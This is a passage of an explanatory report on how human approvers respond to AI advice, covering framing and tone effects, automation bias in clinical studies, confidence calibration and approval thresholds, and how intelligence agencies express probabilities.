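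Loss wording made models take more risks in this study but made them more cautious in Zhang and colleagues', probably because it described different options. In the outbreak case, it presented the safe option as a certain loss ("400 people will die"), which made the gamble more attractive. In the startup case, it applied only to the investment the user was considering. An approver therefore has to check which option the loss wording describes, rather than correct for it by assuming that it always exaggerates danger.

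Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer directly. They cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that framing had little effect on similar choices made by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That may not hold for advice, because Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, a reasoning model, and its recommendation changed in 33.4% of comparisons. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

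### Tone that the model adds

An advisor's own wording can also change the tone of the material it summarizes. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarize product reviews and news interviews. On average, 26.4% of the summaries had a different overall tone (positive, neutral or negative) from the original.

The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Both the university's article and the paper's abstract describe this as people being 32% more likely to buy. That wording can leave readers unsure how large the effect was, because 32 is the difference in percentage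 points, while the relative increase was about 62%.

For this experiment, the researchers picked summaries that had turned negative or neutral reviews positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, such summaries made up only about 4% of the product-review summaries from each of four older models. Summaries more often turned positive reviews neutral. The experiment therefore shows that a large change in tone can change what people choose, but not that AI summaries usually make products sound better.

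The 26.4% figure is also uncertain. A language model judged the tone, and it agreed with reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time, so some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors. One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that the study could not show whether people would have distorted the tone more or less.

Wording can influence readers even when a summary's facts are accurate. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 people summaries of a 1919 general strike and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's text, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote without being told to take a political side. On a five-point scale from conservative to liberal, readers of the GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57 on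 related political questions, and Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47. The difference is small, but checking the summaries for false statements would not have removed it.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a Chinese hospital that gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot routinely cautioned against medication, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Doctors then prescribed less medication to these patients and ordered more tests. The chatbot's slant was partly in what it recommended, not only in its wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. But it shows that a slant can influence what doctors prescribe even if they never use the AI themselves.

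### Instructions and descriptions

An advisor can word its output as an instruction or as a description. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested both wordings on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they believed the man might become violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

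Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from a language model that the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, the instruction version recommended it, while the description version showed no flag.

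Without AI advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. Both were significantly more likely to do so when the AI gave biased instructions. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were then 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the AI gave biased flags instead, there was no significant difference among clinicians or non-experts.

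The evidence that flags prevented the racial disparity is much weaker than the evidence that people followed flags less than instructions. Among clinicians who saw biased flags, the odds of calling the police were 12% higher for African-American men, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 65% higher. The disparity could therefore have been as large as the one under instructions. When the biased model recommended calling the police, an instruction nearly tripled clinicians' odds of doing so (an odds ratio of 2.82, where 1 means no effect). A flag had no detectable effect (0.87), and the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

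Adam and colleagues suggest that flags gave people enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes. This is plausible because a participant can follow an instruction without deciding whether the man is dangerous. A flag is only a claim about danger, which the participant can compare with the call summary before deciding what to do. But the experiment didn't record whether people went back to the summary. The two forms also differed in more than wording, since participants always saw a recommendation with one and often saw nothing with the other.

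Descriptive flags also weakened the effect of good advice. With the unbiased model, the odds ratio for clinicians was 2.74 for instructions and 1.57 for flags, and non-experts showed no significant response to flags. An advisor that is nearly always right might therefore do more good with instructions, at least where a wrong instruction does little damage. Other researchers do not appear to have repeated the experiment directly, so it is unclear how well the result would hold in ordinary clinical work or with today's more fluent models.

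A description can carry value judgements too. *Owning Decisions*, a 2024 paper on AI decision support, argues that descriptive systems leave the person to judge what to do with the information, but that the information is not neutral. A flag for "risk of violence" draws attention to the danger the man might pose, not the danger a police visit might pose to him. In the anticoagulant case, "prescribe 60 mg" is an instruction, and "clearance was 58 eight months ago; 60 mg is the dose for 51 to 95" is a description. "Kidney function adequate for standard dosing" is also phrased as a description, but it directs the doctor to a dose almost as plainly as the instruction does.

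### Changed choices and changed beliefs

Most of these experiments on people measured their choices, not how large they thought the risk was. These include the experiments with McNeil's physicians, Adam and colleagues' clinicians, the readers of product reviews and the students with information cards. The hospital experiment measured what doctors prescribed and ordered. Shu and colleagues measured political opinions. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring perceived risk. They asked three people to rate how risky the model's answers made the action sound, and the raters did not know which wording the model had seen. Loss wording raised the average rating from 3.24 to 3.51 out of 5. But these ratings measure the tone of the advice, not what an approver would believe after reading it.

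Wording can change someone's choice without changing their understanding of the risk. Suppose one doctor reads that 10% of patients die after an operation and another reads that 90% survive. Both may understand that one patient in ten dies, but the wording may lead them to weigh that risk differently and so feel differently about operating. If the wording instead led one of them to expect more deaths than the figures imply, that doctor would be less aware of the actual risk.

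Vicente and Matute measured choices and beliefs separately. They asked 175 students to classify images of tissue samples with help from a simulated AI, which was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, or 16.7%. Beforehand, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure.

| What students read about the AI | Share of wrong recommendations they followed | Their later estimate of its error rate |
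|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 27% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 22% |

Students who were given no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but followed its mistakes most often. Those who read "80% correct" gave higher estimates of the error rate than those who read "20% wrong", yet followed more of the AI's mistakes. The difference in mistakes followed was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents the error wording as more protective. Estimates in the "80% correct" group also varied widely, perhaps because some students entered the accuracy rate by mistake. Still, the results give little reason to assume that approvers who follow bad advice believe the advisor is reliable.

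To separate wording's effect on doctors' risk estimates from its effect on their approvals, researchers could describe the same proposed operation to doctors with either survival or mortality figures. They would ask each doctor whether they would approve it and how many of 100 such patients they expect to die. If the estimates matched but the approvals differed, clearer numbers would probably not solve the problem, because the doctors would already have understood the figures they were given.

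## Approving a ready-made answer or draft

An approver who understands every figure on the screen can still sign a bad order, because checking a finished answer doesn't require the same steps as producing one. To choose an anticoagulant dose from scratch, a doctor has to look up the patient's creatinine clearance and will probably see the date of the test beside it. If the doctor instead receives a draft order for 60 mg of edoxaban, they only have to decide whether anything is wrong with it. They can do that without opening the laboratory page, and the order looks fine because 60 mg is a common dose.

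It is also harder to know when to stop checking an answer than when to stop working one out. A doctor making a diagnosis has to continue until they have one, but a doctor checking someone else's may find no fault after 20 seconds, either because the diagnosis is sound or because they haven't looked hard enough. Most proposals from a good advisor are sound, so people who stop checking once an answer seems plausible usually approve a sound one anyway.

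### Mammograms with suggested ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the AI, which let them choose which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

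| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Across the 40 mammograms, these figures work out to about 71% correct for the very experienced radiologists and 62% for the inexperienced ones. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%, which is higher than the inexperienced radiologists' score and barely lower than that of the very experienced ones.

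Every rating in the test came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms alone. Some may simply have been difficult, as some images were in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. In that study, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from images, first alone and then with invented AI diagnoses. They did worse on the three images with wrong AI diagnoses even before they saw those diagnoses, although the gap widened afterwards. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same care.

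In a later experiment, the same people read mammograms first without a commercial AI product and then with it. They were ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) gives the results for 14 cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% six weeks later, with the AI's marks on the screen.

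Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less carefully in those cases, fixing their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the large fall in detection, so many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

False alarms had a different effect. In 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The marks carried suspicion scores out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10, the number of readers who wanted to recall the patient fell from six to two. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a useful product would be, so the experiment can indicate how readers respond to AI errors but not how often those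 errors would harm patients.

### Draft replies to patients

A draft gives the approver more to check than a single rating does. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the study.

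Four of the drafts were flawed. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes, can kill within days or even hours.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet in a survey afterwards, 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% found them trustworthy.

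Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. Hospitals should therefore be wary of counting edits as evidence of careful review, because a physician can soften the tone and add a greeting without questioning the diagnosis.

The ketoacidosis draft shows why this happens. Every sentence in a reply about stomach bugs can be accurate, so to find the error the physician has to go back to the original message and ask what else could explain the child's symptoms, a step that seemed to be done already. Five of the 20 physicians caught it. Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons why the others missed it, including workload and a tendency to overlook other diagnoses when the AI's answer seems plausible. They also note that most drafts were fine, which may have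 made the physicians less watchful. All 20 worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

Clinicians don't accept every draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis led by Dartmouth researchers in which drafts often missed the clinical context and needed editing. People can easily reject an obviously unhelpful draft. Neither finding shows how many errors remained in the replies clinicians sent.

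### Wrong advice from language models

Training on the weaknesses of language models doesn't fully protect physicians from the models' errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

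Physicians with error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it didn't test whether flawed advice was worse than none. A similar trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points, which suggests that physicians without the cues missed errors they could have caught.

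People can also accept advice from a system they have seen fail repeatedly. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short cases that came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it had been correct.

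Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 correct ones (83.5%). The researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections; excluding them raises the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations only to 51.7%. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, trust was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones.

Choudhury and colleagues warn that their averages don't establish that people noticed the errors and went along with them anyway. Participants may have distrusted the wrong recommendations they rejected and fully trusted the ones they accepted, which would also produce a lower average. Most participants were nurses, whose jobs may not involve making such diagnoses alone. They also had only two options, whereas in research Choudhury and colleagues cite from intensive care units, clinicians often accepted part of an AI's treatment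 advice, rejected another part or delayed acting.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, the condition in the anticoagulant example. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants in 10%.

### The benefits of correct advice

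Readers of experiments with planted errors will overestimate the danger if they forget how often real AI advice is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews randomized trials in which doctors used AI on actual patients. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Both results include any harm the AI's mistakes did to detection, so AI improved detection on balance in these trials.

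The benefit is less certain when the AI gives a full diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians either didn't get its best answers or didn't accept them.

Physicians sometimes improve their decisions after seeing AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions, and after each answer they could consult GPT-4's advice and revise. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. At first, only 12% of the physicians chose the correct answer, which was to send the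 patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days.

Goh and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial shows that physicians accept good advice but doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had already made.

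The strongest evidence of resistance to AI advice comes from a study of 223 dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). The dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. For each lesion, they recorded their own answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's, and could then move the slider. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24.

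The dermatologists in this group ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of these (10%) and stayed wrong in 1,245. In 569 cases, the dermatologist started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist followed the AI in 82 of these (14%). Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

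### Why the results differ

Part of the contrast comes from what each study counted. Küper and colleagues' 14% covers only dermatologists who had started with the right answer. Across all 1,115 cases with wrong advice, the final answer was wrong in 56%, about the same as for Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists. But the dermatologists had been wrong in 49% of those cases before they saw the AI's advice, so the advice raised their error rate by only seven percentage points.

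| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Errors without advice | Errors when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Unknown | 55–80%, depending on experience |
| Biro and colleagues | 22% | Unknown | 67% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | Unknown | 50% |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | 29% | 61% |
| Küper and colleagues | 21% | 49% | 56% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they include people's errors without advice. Wrong advice added 32 points to the error rate of the mammogram readers and seven to that of the dermatologists. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the dermatologists had recorded their own answer moments earlier, while the mammogram readers had last judged the images six weeks before. People who have just committed to an answer tend to keep it, whether the advice against it is good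 or bad.

Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. In the mammography experiment with simulated AI, inexperienced radiologists were the most easily drawn towards a rating that was too high. But experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI in general, so they also used less of its good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and can also be harmed most by wrong ones.

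Despite their experience, the NHS readers missed cancers that the AI had missed. An expert can dispute a wrong rating by comparing it with their own impression, but when the AI marks nothing, they have to search the whole image as if the AI were not there. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. They were more accurate overall, but they would have paid less attention to a cancer outside the flagged areas.

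People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. Choudhury and colleagues found a similar problem in an exploratory analysis. Participants trusted the AI less on cases they considered difficult, but their trust also depended less on whether its advice was right. Even when checking is easy, people may not do it. At least 13 of 20 physicians missed the misspelled drug name, though they could have spotted it without opening the patient's chart.

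Biro and colleagues note that complacency grows as automation becomes more reliable. Real approvers see fewer errors than people in these experiments, so they may catch a smaller share of them. A more accurate advisor can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If 22 of every 100 drafts are flawed and physicians miss two-thirds of those, about 15 flawed replies reach patients. If a better advisor produced only two flawed drafts per 100 and physicians missed 90% of those, fewer than two would reach patients. Patients would be much safer, although the physicians' review would add very little protection.

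Frequent errors don't reliably make people careful either. The nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations from a system that was wrong more often than right. Approvers may also misjudge how often a system is wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested radiographers with an AI that had done well on its developers' test images. On X-rays from an Australian hospital, the AI was right in only 12 of 21 examinations.

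### Whether the approver knew of the risk

These studies record errors that people approved, but not what those people knew at the time. A physician who sent the stomach-bug reply may never have thought of ketoacidosis, or may have considered it and judged it too unlikely to mention.

Some measurements come close to showing whether approvers know the risks. Eye tracking shows where a reader looked, but a reader can look straight at a cancer without recognizing it. Choudhury and colleagues' trust ratings show how credible nurses found a recommendation, but not what they thought would happen to the patient if it was wrong. Asking people how sure they are may not help much. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

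Biro and colleagues' survey is the best hint that people were unaware of the risks. Fifteen of the 20 physicians called the drafts safe, but only one of the 20 had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 had just sent a patient a flawed reply. However, the survey question covered the drafts in general, so a physician could have thought them safe overall but still doubted the one about the child.

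## Confidence scores and probability words

Approvers rarely have time to check every proposal closely, so designers add confidence displays to show which ones are most likely to be wrong. A display of "90% sure" is useful only if about nine in ten of the proposals that carry it are right and the approver knows whether a 10% chance of error is acceptable.

### Calibration and the approval threshold

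Researchers can't tell from a single proposal whether a 90% confidence score was accurate, because the proposal turns out either right or wrong. To test calibration, they group many past proposals with known outcomes by stated confidence, then compare each group's stated confidence with the share that were right.

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened. For each of N proposals, the researcher takes the stated probability p that it is right, subtracts the outcome o (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong) and squares the difference. The score is the average:

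Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an advisor drafts 100 orders and 70 are right. If it displays 90% on all of them, it scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than displaying 50% every time. If it displays 70% on all of them, it is calibrated and scores 0.21, but a figure that never changes can't help the approver find the 30 wrong orders. Another advisor might display 90% on 60 orders, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is also calibrated, and it scores 0.15 because its figures separate safer orders from riskier ones.

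The approver then has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose that approving a right order gains 1, approving a wrong one loses 5, and refusing gains or loses nothing. If the chance of error is e, the average result of approving is:

(1 − e) × 1 − e × 5 = 1 − 6e

The expected gain from signing is positive only if e, the chance of error, is below one in six, or about 16.7%. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the display implies a 10% chance of error, the approver should sign and expect to gain 0.4 per order. But if the true chance is 30%, signing loses 0.8 per order on average, and the approver should refuse.

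In the example with 100 orders, if the display shows 90% for every order, an approver who trusts it signs them all and loses 80 overall (70 gained, 150 lost). If it shows 70% for every order, the approver refuses them all and ends with zero. With the more discriminating display, the approver signs only the 60 orders marked 90% and gains 24.

Miscalibration changes the decision only if it moves the implied chance of error across the approver's threshold. If the threshold is between 15% and 18%, a display that implies a 2% chance of error when the truth is 8% is off by a factor of four, but the approver should sign either way. A display that implies 15% when the truth is 18% is much closer, but it leads the approver to sign when they shouldn't.

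The threshold also depends on how much harm a refusal does. If refusing leaves a patient without an anticoagulant overnight, and that harm is given a value of 1, signing is the better choice until the chance of error reaches one in three. A doctor who knew the true chance of error was 30% could then reasonably sign.

### What one number leaves out

A confidence figure doesn't show how bad an error would be. If a wrong order did 50 units of harm instead of 5, the threshold would fall from one in six to one in 51, or about 2%. It may be sensible for a doctor to sign any order for a skin cream marked 90% or higher, but reckless to do the same for anticoagulants.

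The figure also doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. Two advisors might both display 80%, one after comparing the patient with thousands of similar people and the other after comparing her with ten. A little more information could change the second estimate a lot, so an approver given that estimate has more reason to wait for another test.

Finally, the figure can't account for anything the system never considered. In the anticoagulant case, "dose match 97%" assumes that the patient's creatinine clearance is still in the range for 60 mg. If there is an 80% chance that it is, the order has only about a 78% chance of being right (0.97 × 0.80). The chance of error is then about 22% rather than 3%, which is above the one-in-six threshold. Routine testing might not reveal the problem, because the figure could be well calibrated across all patients, most of whom have recent kidney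 tests, and still be far too high for this patient.

### How people use confidence displays

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people attempt 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, as it was on eight puzzles. The label was reversed on seven puzzles and medium on five.

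Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels but by only 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated ones. Participants who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence than with low confidence, although most kept it in both cases. Low confidence was also harmful when the AI was right, because most participants who had started with a wrong answer rejected the AI's correction.

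The 20-point gain probably overstates what a real calibrated display can achieve. Answers given 90% confidence by a calibrated system are still wrong one time in ten, but no wrong answer here had a calibrated label of high confidence. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gain.

Participants saw calibrated and miscalibrated confidence labels mixed together. Excluding the medium labels, only 8 of 15 correctly indicated whether to trust the advice, about what random labelling would produce, yet participants followed them. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Calibration made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 for calibrated advice against 2.09 for miscalibrated advice). A hospital that chooses a tool by asking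 staff which one they find useful might therefore end up with the one that expresses the most confidence.

Not everyone agrees that displays should always be calibrated. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, because people interpret probabilities imperfectly. They warn that overstating confidence could backfire in high-stakes work, where users may not notice when it is unjustified.

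Even accurate labels may not improve decisions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A system that was right 75% of the time advised them. About half also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these meant 90% and 60%.

Those students did use the labels. They accepted more of the advice labeled "highly" confident, both right and wrong. When the label was "somewhat" confident, they took longer and rejected more of both. But they were no better at telling right advice from wrong, and overall they did no better than students without labels.

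The approval threshold helps explain this. If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, a student who can't check the advice should follow it whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The advice met that condition at both 60% and 90%, so neither label was a reason to reject it. The lower label could help only by prompting better checks, and although the students slowed down, their checks apparently didn't improve. The paper contrasts this with a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. Pilots who had confidence information followed bad advice less often than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability.

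An AI system can also make people more confident without showing a confidence score. The software in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* underlined behaviours in children's records that matched the criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis, but showed no probabilities. Twenty-one clinicians made 84 decisions, half of them with the software. Their confidence averaged 1.33 with it and 1.09 without, on a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident). Their accuracy was 57% with it and 67% without.

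Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The increase in confidence had a p-value of .058, although the paper's discussion calls it significant. The analysis appears to have treated the 84 decisions as independent, even though each clinician made four of them. The experiment gives only weak evidence that the software raised confidence, and no clear evidence that it changed accuracy.

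Most of the rise in confidence came from clinicians who had not finished their medical training. Their average rose from 0.70 to 1.15, while the average for fully trained clinicians rose from 1.45 to 1.50. The software gave trainees a wrong suggestion in only four decisions, and they got all four wrong, with an average confidence of 1.25. Four decisions are too few to draw conclusions from, but in those cases the trainees could not have told from their own confidence that they were wrong.

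### What intelligence agencies learned about probability words

Many advisors express confidence in words, and intelligence agencies have struggled for decades with the ambiguity this creates. In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

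Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance. They had agreed on a phrase after spending a long time on the wording, but they still disagreed about how likely an attack was.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned a number to each of five levels of likelihood. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. They wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, much like the "unknown" verdict in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Some of Kent's colleagues objected that the table gave language a false precision, and he stopped trying to make it standard.

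David Wark's later survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that some phrases were much clearer than others. Among the analysts, 90% put "probably" within 10 percentage points of 75%. Only 49% came within 10 points of the most common answer for "serious possibility", and 55% did so for "we believe". Policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than analysts, so they might take a warning less seriously than the analyst who wrote it intended.

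The current US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), defines seven levels of likelihood. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80%, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. These ranges prevent misunderstandings as large as the one in 1951, but they can still be too wide for a particular decision. If an order is "very likely" right, the chance of error is between 5 and 20%, which could be above or below the one-in-six threshold (about 17%).

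The directive also requires analysts to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Their confidence depends on factors such as the quality and quantity of the sources and how well they understand the topic. Analysts must not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A draft order that followed this rule might read: "60 mg is probably the right dose. Confidence in this is low, because the last kidney test was eight months ago." A single percentage would not tell the doctor that the kidney test is old, or that repeating it could be the next step.

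In practice, analysts and their readers have found the distinction hard to apply. According to a National Intelligence University (NIU) paper covering events up to April 2019, the two judgements rest on much the same factors. In its example, analysts say a country will "almost certainly" invade tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgement, which makes no sense because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. NIU also found that agencies defined confidence levels differently and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The 2002 estimate on Iraq, whose public version left out many caveats, stated confidence levels without explaining them.

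The idea of using two scales predates the directive. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment that put percentages into two of its main product lines, according to a CIA article. According to NIU, the agency also used letters to show how much its analysts trusted the source material, and later dropped the experiment. The confusion NIU describes continued after ICD 203 separated the two judgements in 2015, but ODNI approved the standards again in June 2023.

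### Explaining an AI system's uncertainty to senior officials

When analysts use AI, they may have to explain its limits to officials who don't know how it works. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this through interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and government officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a fictional threat to an election, using assessments that supposedly drew on an AI system.

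The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They trusted it more to detect events than to explain their causes, and they didn't think its findings alone justified high-stakes action. A few wanted details such as how the models had performed in tests, but others could not have used those details, and one said they knew too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. Officials with technical expertise led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it.

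Their caution may not be typical. They knew researchers were observing them, and Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less reassurance as AI becomes more familiar.

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages. Analysts would start with details such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They would summarize these as the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then combine the two into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help them choose the probability words and the confidence statement in the final assessment. Officials could also ask for the technical details or attend a short expert briefing before a major decision.

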